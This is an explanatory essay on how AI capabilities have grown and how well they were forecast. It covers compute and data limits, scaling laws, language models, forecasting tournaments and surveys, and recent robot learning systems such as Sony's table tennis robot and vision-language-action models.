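Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing uses tens of gigawatts of electricity, comparable to New York state. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more doublings would bring the record to the equivalent of 6 million H100s by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site is expected to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, so another company would have to build a much larger site for the trend to hold.

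Chips are a looser limit for now. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If training runs at 40% of the chips' top speed, a run the size of Grok 4 would have occupied about 1% of that stock for 100 days. But training compute has been growing 5× a year and the stock 2.6×, so the largest run's share of the stock nearly doubles each year. At these rates the largest run would need every AI chip in the world in about seven years, and companies also need chips to serve their customers.

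Epoch AI expects the leading companies to reach this limit earlier. They have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but within a few years they may be able to grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI reports that the capacity sold each quarter now grows about 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months are a poor investment, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. Training time has been growing 1.4× a year. If it stops growing, fivefold annual growth in computing power falls to about 3.6-fold, unless companies buy chips even faster.

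Money may run short before electricity does. At growth of 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $525 billion in five years, well above the 1% of American GDP at which Cotra capped spending. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together invest more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Anthropic has promised to buy about $895 billion of computing, according to the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), and in the third quarter it had revenue of about $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion. If investors lose patience, the growth in compute could slow within a year or two, even if engineers could sustain it.

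The supply of human writing is limited too. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable text, and that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by training models on text that other models write and on problems that the models attempt repeatedly. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, a restriction much like that on AlphaGo Zero's practice games.

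## 2020 to 2024: Language models, and forecasts that proved too slow

The game-playing programs needed a score and a simulator, and most skilled work has neither. But people write a lot at work, from textbooks and court rulings to computer code. A language model learns from this writing by predicting what comes next. It needs no simulator, because the text shows whether each prediction was right.

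At each point in the text, the network reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could follow. Training adjusts its connections to reduce the average of

−log *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁)

where *s*ₜ is the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 1.39 if the network gave that token a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%. To write something, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

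Predicting text well can take a lot of knowledge. Completing "the capital of Mongolia is" takes geography, and completing the last line of a worked sum takes arithmetic. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, which had trained on about 300 billion tokens, could translate, answer questions or correct grammar after reading a few typed examples, without further training. DQN had needed a new network for every Atari game. This breadth made language models more informative about general capability than another system that excelled at a single game.

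### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed that the prediction error falls as networks grow. If the network has enough text and training time, the error is proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of adjustable connections. A network ten times as large therefore has about 16% less error. They found similar formulas for the amount of text and the training compute, and all three are known as scaling laws.

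In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put network size and text into one formula:

error = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

Here *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. Two DeepMind models show how much the choice matters:

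| Model | Connections | Training tokens | Operations | Error from the formula | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 60% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 67.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the connections, so developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used. Its error in predicting text was only slightly lower, but it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

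Scaling laws made part of AI progress predictable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but nobody could tell from that forecast what the model would be able to do.

### Abilities nobody had programmed

Arithmetic is a good example. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion connections got two-digit sums right only about half the time. The full version, with 175 billion, solved all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test and 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Nobody had written a rule for carrying digits or set arithmetic as a goal.

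Researchers called such abilities "emergent" when they were absent in small models and present in large ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the suddenness often comes from how people score the test, because steady improvement in the underlying skill can produce a jump in the score. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time scores about 3%, and one that does so 90% of the time scores about 35%.

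The objection seems right about many of the jumps, but it does little to help forecasters. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to the person who needs the answer, so a jump in the score can also be a jump in usefulness. Anyone who looked only at final scores in 2021 would have seen several tests on which models could do almost nothing, with little sign of which tests they would soon do well on.

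### Reward and prediction

Some leading researchers had expected general capability to come from reinforcement learning instead. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo work, and three colleagues proposed that perception, memory, language and social skill can all be understood as ways of getting more reward. A squirrel that needs food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them, and nobody has to set these skills as separate goals. Silver and colleagues conjectured that a powerful reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence in practice, though they gave no guarantee about how much experience it would need. They doubted that predicting text alone would produce general intelligence, and thought that learning from a fixed dataset might solve only problems that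 the data already largely solved.

The field developed in nearly the opposite order. Models first gained most of their breadth by learning to predict text, and developers then used reinforcement learning to shape how the models applied it. In 2022 OpenAI asked people to compare a model's answers, trained a second network to predict which answer they would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion connections trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

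This does not refute *Reward is Enough*, which was about what could produce intelligence, not what would do so soonest. The paper may also prove right that going well beyond the human record requires reward, and developers have relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning since 2024. But anyone who used the paper to predict where the next advances would come from would have been watching the wrong programs.

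### Gato: games, a robot arm and text in one network

A year later, another DeepMind team trained one network on games, robot control and text, with hardly any use of reward. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned this material into sequences of tokens that a language model's network could process. Their program, Gato, represents pieces of words as whole numbers below 32,000. It divides the range of each joint position or motor force into 1,024 steps and gives those the next 1,024 numbers. It takes in pictures as squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The team trained Gato to predict the next token, but counted errors only on text and actions, so it never had to predict what it would see next.

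Gato learned 604 tasks, mostly from recordings of specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. In training Gato, the researchers used reward only to select episodes, keeping those that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained level. Because many tasks look alike at the start, they usually showed Gato part of a successful demonstration before each test.

On a scale where random play is 0% and the specialist is 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the tasks. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. A similar network trained on Atari alone did so on 44, so Gato lost some skill by being trained more broadly. It was also small, with 1.2 billion connections, because it had to control a real robot arm 20 times a second.

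Gato showed that a single network could hold hundreds of skills, which weakened one of the standard complaints about game-playing agents, that a network trained on one game was useless at the next. It was much weaker evidence of generalisation, because researchers had already trained a specialist for nearly every skill it had. Nando de Freitas, who helped build it, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that the remaining work was about scale. Scale did matter a great deal, but the models that became broadly capable did so mainly by learning from text, and text and captioned pictures together made up less than 15% of Gato's training. The vision-language-action models that control robots later used a similar design.

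### A contest to predict test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how quickly models would improve. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score that any model would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The results for 2022 were:

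| Test | What it measures | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for models. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, came within two points of that score three years early.

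The MATH and MMLU results both exceeded the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated, a result that high would have happened about one time in twenty. The forecasters had some excuses, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% by *2026*.

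Timing made the miss look larger, though, because Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score for June 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. They would still have been badly wrong about 2023, for which they expected 21%.

Forecasts made after Minerva were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts with the June 2023 scores, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, published in July 2022, which is about as good a result as two questions can give. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although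 Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could check those too. He had correctly expected MMLU to improve mainly through scaling up. For MATH, he guessed afterwards that about 11 points of the gain came from a larger network, more text and a better balance between them, and about 8 from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had forgotten to allow for the extra text. By 1 January 2025 the best MATH score was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

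### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to test whether specialists predict their subject better than skilled forecasters do. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, who are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

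Participants first forecast alone, then debated with others of their own type and later in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. They typically spent dozens of hours on this over four months, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

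| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three test scores, these figures are presumably the chances of a result at least as high as the real one. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on such figures over many questions, so both groups expected progress to be too slow, the superforecasters by a wide margin. However, four outcomes are a small sample, and because all of them depended on language models getting better at reasoning, they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

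Minerva seems to explain some of the difference between the groups. Steinhardt notes that in the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024. Experts gave a much higher probability, possibly because more of them had heard about Minerva before the deadline. If so, their advantage came partly from hearing news in their own field sooner, which is useful but different from understanding AI better.

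Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple formula that continued the existing trend.

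The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whom to trust about the long run, where the groups disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument changed neither group's views much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

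The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-run risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. An accurate forecast about the MATH benchmark is therefore not much reason to trust someone more on extinction risk. A more direct test comes in 2030, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom is to judge whether AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would say yes, and experts gave 9%.

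### Thirteen years in fourteen months

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, asking again when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents' combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys took place over fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

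The change does not seem to come from asking different people. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, up from two, but those from the original two held similar views to the rest. The wording of the question again made a large difference. Respondents who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both waits were shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

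Forecasts for particular skills changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, though for 11 of them it moved later. It is odd that the forecast for "every task" moved 13 years earlier while those for individual tasks hardly changed. Perhaps ChatGPT's broad abilities convinced people that separate skills would be combined sooner, but some of the shift may reflect the excitement of 2023. GPT-3 and Chinchilla were already public in the summer of 2022, so respondents to the earlier survey could have seen much of the evidence.

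The forecast for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116, but in all three surveys it was more than 60 years later than the forecast for every task. The researchers say they do not know why, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption.

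The order of the questions may matter most. As in 2016, respondents considered particular jobs before all occupations, and they also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Someone who has just pictured the hardest parts of a job they know well will probably give a later date than someone thinking of "tasks" in the abstract. This would explain the gap but not show which answer is better, since thinking about real jobs might correct a careless guess or make people underestimate machines at the work they are proudest of.

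Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement strengthens the case for them. It probably does, but less than it would if the methods were independent. Forecasters using all three methods responded to the same few language models, and they read each other's work. For example, one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

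### An analysis that found no overall bias

The best evidence against a general habit of underestimating AI comes from forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each of those 69, an analyst calculated how much of the crowd's probability lay below the true value. If the crowd had no bias, these figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the analyst found no significant departure from an even spread. An earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

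The even spread came from errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI, because one group of questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and short-term counts of papers rise and fall with conference deadlines. Apart from those, people fairly consistently underestimated test scores, and there is some evidence that they did not underestimate the economic effects. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether the crowd later corrected itself. It seems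 to have done so on test scores, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close.

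## 2020 to 2026: Robots that learn physical skills

Forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated how quickly robots would learn to fold laundry and assemble LEGO. One likely reason is that robots have nothing like the internet to learn from, since hardly anyone has recorded the movements and forces of their fingers while buttoning a shirt. Since 2020, roboticists have tried to get around this shortage in two ways. Some train a robot in a single skill in simulation, where practice is easy, until it matches an expert. Others train one model on recordings of many different tasks, much as developers did with text, and hope it will handle new tasks and places.

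### Drone racing and table tennis

Drone racing was an early success for training in simulation. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a small drone with its own camera and computer, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy took less than an hour to train on one workstation. Table tennis lacks fixed targets like the gates on a race course, and the opponent tries to hit the ball where the robot can't return it.

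*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche et al., 2026) describes Ace, a robot built by the research company Sony AI. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) explains how Ace tracks the ball. Nine ordinary cameras locate it 200 times a second, to within millimetres. Three other units keep the ball in view with moving mirrors and telephoto lenses, and measure its spin up to 700 times a second. Their sensors register only changes in the scene, which avoids the delay of capturing a complete image.

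Ace reacts in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres before Ace reacts and 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table, before the player does. A person therefore has to guess much of the shot from the opponent's body and racket, while Ace has time to measure it.

The policy for rallies learned entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. During training, a second network called the critic estimated how well the policy was doing, much as AlphaGo's value network estimated who was winning. The engineers gave the critic perfect information about the simulated game, but gave the policy only the kind of sensor readings it would get in a real match. Guided by the critic, the policy learned to combine these readings and anticipate the ball's path. The policy didn't need the critic after training, just as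 BRETT no longer needed to be told where the bottle was. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, said he hadn't thought this would work. The policy ran on the real arm without further training.

In April 2025 Ace played five elite players and two professionals. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that the elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both matches against the professionals, though it won a game against one of them. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace consistently returned over 75% of shots at spins of up to 450 radians a second, or about 72 turns a second. Ace also won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who won eight this way between them. It returned some balls that had bounced off the net, which are rare and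 hard to simulate.

Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of its matches against eight more between February and April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi, February | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
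| Shiomi, March | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The table fits her estimate only roughly, because Ono, the lowest-ranked player Ace faced, won every match. His style may have suited this opponent. The players were also meeting Ace for the first time, and people might do better with practice. Hirano found it hard to play an opponent with no emotions to read. Sony AI says the matches followed official rules, but several games ended 11–10, and the standard rules require a two-point lead.

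Most of the improvement over the year came from retraining. The engineers made the policy network about twice as large and the critic about eight times as large, and added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive. They also corrected the simulator using shots from real matches, so Ace needed stronger opponents to get better. Some of the improvement was mechanical, as the engineers made the robot more than 4 kilograms lighter and put stronger motors in two joints.

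Ace has a dozen sensors around the court and an eight-jointed arm built for table tennis, which no human player has. The matches therefore show that a specialised machine can beat professionals, which is a weaker result than beating them with human senses and a human body. But the hardware doesn't fully explain the wins. People had been building table tennis robots since 1983, and according to Sony AI none had got past amateur level in competitive play. Ace also can't put as much spin on the ball as professionals do, so it isn't winning by overpowering them.

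Like the game-playing programs, Ace had a task that engineers could score and simulate. But the simulator did not model the fastest shots accurately, and some of Ace's smashes that landed on the simulated table flew too far on the real one. A bedsheet or a bag of rubbish is much harder to simulate than a ball, which is one reason many companies working on household robots have relied on recordings of real tasks.

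### Turning words and pictures into movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, which gives it some ability to recognize a mug or interpret "the largest plate". They then train it on recordings of robots at work. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's arms remotely.

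The American company Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0.7, in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues explain how it works. Their co-authors include Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, who had trained BRETT eleven years earlier. The model has about 5 billion connections, compared with BRETT's 92,000. It receives images from up to four cameras, some earlier frames, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. It uses these to produce the next 50 movements, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer plan.

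Training adjusts the network to increase the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

where *a* is the series of movements in the recording, *o* is what the robot had recently observed and *C* is the instruction with any other guidance. This is much like training a language model, with movements in place of the next token.

A smaller network, called the action expert, produces the movements. Gato had to choose each joint position from 1,024 fixed values, but the action expert can produce any value. It starts with 50 random movements and adjusts them five times, each time making them more like the movements in the recordings. The random start is useful because there is often more than one good way to do something. If the robot goes around a mug on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, a network that predicted the average path would knock the mug over. Because the action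 expert starts from random movements, it can produce either path.

Helix, a model from the American robot maker Figure, splits the work between two networks. Figure's *Helix* describes a larger, slower one that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one that turns the result into movements 200 times a second. The later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a third network to control the whole body. Figure trained it in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, using domain randomisation, the method behind OpenAI's robot hand. A robot can therefore learn to balance in simulation and to fold towels from recordings.

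### What π0.7 could do

Recordings of robots vary a lot in quality, and a model that copies all of them will copy the clumsy ones too. Developers used to throw bad recordings away. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. They trained eight models on increasingly large shares of their laundry recordings, adding the best ones first. The extra data could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels the robot kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell. This lets a company learn from its robots' failures, which are plentiful.

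On laundry, espresso making and box building, π0.7 did about as well as earlier models that the company had tuned separately for each job with reinforcement learning. It was faster than those models at building boxes and at the more varied laundry task. Unlike Gato, which had lost some skill by training so broadly, π0.7 replaced several narrow models without an obvious loss.

A harder test was to fold shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who were also folding shirts on that machine for the first time. The teleoperators would have done far better with their own hands. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better, whereas in its training data from smaller robots the human operators had often tilted the gripper.

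The researchers also tried instructions that went against the model's training, such as putting the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub for dirty dishes. Earlier versions tended to ignore these instructions and do what the recordings had shown. π0.7 followed the instructions much more often.

### The sweet potato in the air fryer

The most disputed result involves cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task that nobody had steered the robot's arms through at any point. π0.7 failed when a person simply asked it to do this, but it could do it when somebody talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then trained another model to give these instructions, and the robot did about as well without a person.

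Physical Intelligence presents this as a new combination of familiar skills. It found just two episodes involving an air fryer in its own robot data, and in both the robot only closed it. But it had also trained the model on DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in one DROID video, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. This is nearly the same task, with a bottle instead of a sweet potato.

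The company replies that those episodes are quite different from its own robot's task. It also concedes that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model with so much varied training data, and argues that it makes no practical difference whether a robot generalised or remixed something similar. That seems right for a customer who already has an air fryer, but less so for forecasting. A model that combines skills should also be able to use appliances that appear in no recordings, while one that needs a close match will improve only as fast as people can collect examples.

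The air fryer result can't settle whether the model combines skills, because the model had seen something very similar and a person had supplied the plan. Another of the paper's experiments is better evidence. The researchers trained one model without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth, then tested both on short tasks that neither had practised. The first did much worse, although both had the same amount of data. Variety evidently helps with unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect if the model were combining skills, but varied data is also more likely to contain a close match to the task. A cleaner test would be to retrain the model without any recordings of air fryers.

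### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that it had kept out of the training data. According to Gulf News, a humanoid robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. Figure used a fixed version of the model for each chore and did not adjust it between homes.

The company also measured how much the model gained from pretraining on a large collection of human behaviour. In unfamiliar surroundings, the robot completed the whole task 56% of the time with pretraining, against 9% for a comparable model without it.

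Long chores are hard for robots because errors compound from step to step. If a robot succeeds at each of *n* steps with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the chore with probability *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, it completes a ten-step chore about 60% of the time. To complete 99% of ten-step chores, it would need to succeed at 99.9% of the steps, which means making about one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

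If Figure's chores had ten steps each, a 9% success rate per chore would mean about 79% success per step, and 56% would mean about 94%. Pretraining would then have removed roughly three quarters of the errors at each step. The way errors accumulate over many steps helps to explain why a robot can look almost ready for use in a short video and still be useless for an afternoon's housework.

The formula underestimates the success rate if the robot notices its mistakes. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, it would complete the ten-step chore about 98% of the time. Figure says that Helix 2.5 can recover from mistakes without help, which probably accounts for part of its performance. But some mistakes allow no second try, such as dropping a glass that breaks.

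### Google's robots, from light bulbs to Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes two main models that work together. One plans a task lasting several minutes and checks its progress, and the other moves the robot. A smaller version runs on the robot itself, and can adapt to a new two-armed machine in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the company's success rates:

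| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
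| | Sort different tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Screwing in a bulb is harder for the robot than unscrewing one, which only takes gripping and turning. To screw one in, the robot has to line up the thread first, and a small error there ruins the attempt. BRETT succeeded more than 36% of the time at screwing caps on bottles in 2015, but it had practised that one task with the bottle in nearly the same place, and it had a simple gripper instead of a hand with 22 movable joints. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the company says that handling things with several fingers remains challenging.

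Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and 20% to 30% faster work. These gains are relative, so the 40% success rate on the ziplock bag, for example, would rise to between 52% and 80% if they applied to it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity", which success rates in that range wouldn't justify.

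The most practical test took place on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order the cars needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apollo's maker Apptronik, said the models had improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory.

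凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If the 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a tray of ten would be entirely correct only about two times in three. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who heads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many.

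### Is robotics following language models?

Parada's choice shows up across the industry. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review of the field for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain estimated from interviews that robots picking items in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. A DYNA Robotics robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder clothes such as jeans. They averaged about 52% on deliberately awkward tasks, such as turning a key in a lock. The robots were less reliable when the work was more varied or delicate.

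Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is getting robots to handle new objects and places, and that speed is a lesser one. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but an owner who is out all day may not care whether the laundry takes half an hour or three hours. Physical Intelligence similarly explains that most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses because robots that generalise poorly are good enough where nothing unexpected happens.

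Some well-known roboticists doubt that more of the same kind of data will fix this. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have no comparable supply of data. He thought companies should first use conventional engineering to make robots useful, then let them collect data as they work. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued the same year that humanoids would not learn dexterity from videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, he wrote, and video captures none of the information they detect.

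Figure is trying to close the gap with an app that collects more video of people's everyday activity than any laboratory could. *Introducing Index* reports that users upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 1,800 years of video a year. At that rate it would take about 55 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years, but only a little over five if the rate doubled every year. An hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, so this shows only that the shortage may end sooner than Goldberg's figure suggests. The videos also don't answer Brooks's objection, because they contain no touch data. Figure has added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips, but the people filming themselves don't wear any.

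The optimists' best reply is that robots seem to learn more from human video when they are also trained on more robot data. Physical Intelligence found that a model trained on little robot data represented human and robot movements quite differently. As the robot data became larger and more varied, these representations became more alike, and the model did better on tasks that only people had demonstrated. Levine expects fast progress once robots are useful enough to gather data at work. In September 2025, his median estimate was that a robot could run a household by itself in about five years.

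Rivière and Denain see early signs in robotics of the change that language models went through in the late 2010s, when adapting a broadly trained model became better than training a new one for each task. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broad model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. Figure's result of 56% against 9% is consistent with this. People who still judge robots by the ones that fell over in 2015 are badly underestimating the progress since then.

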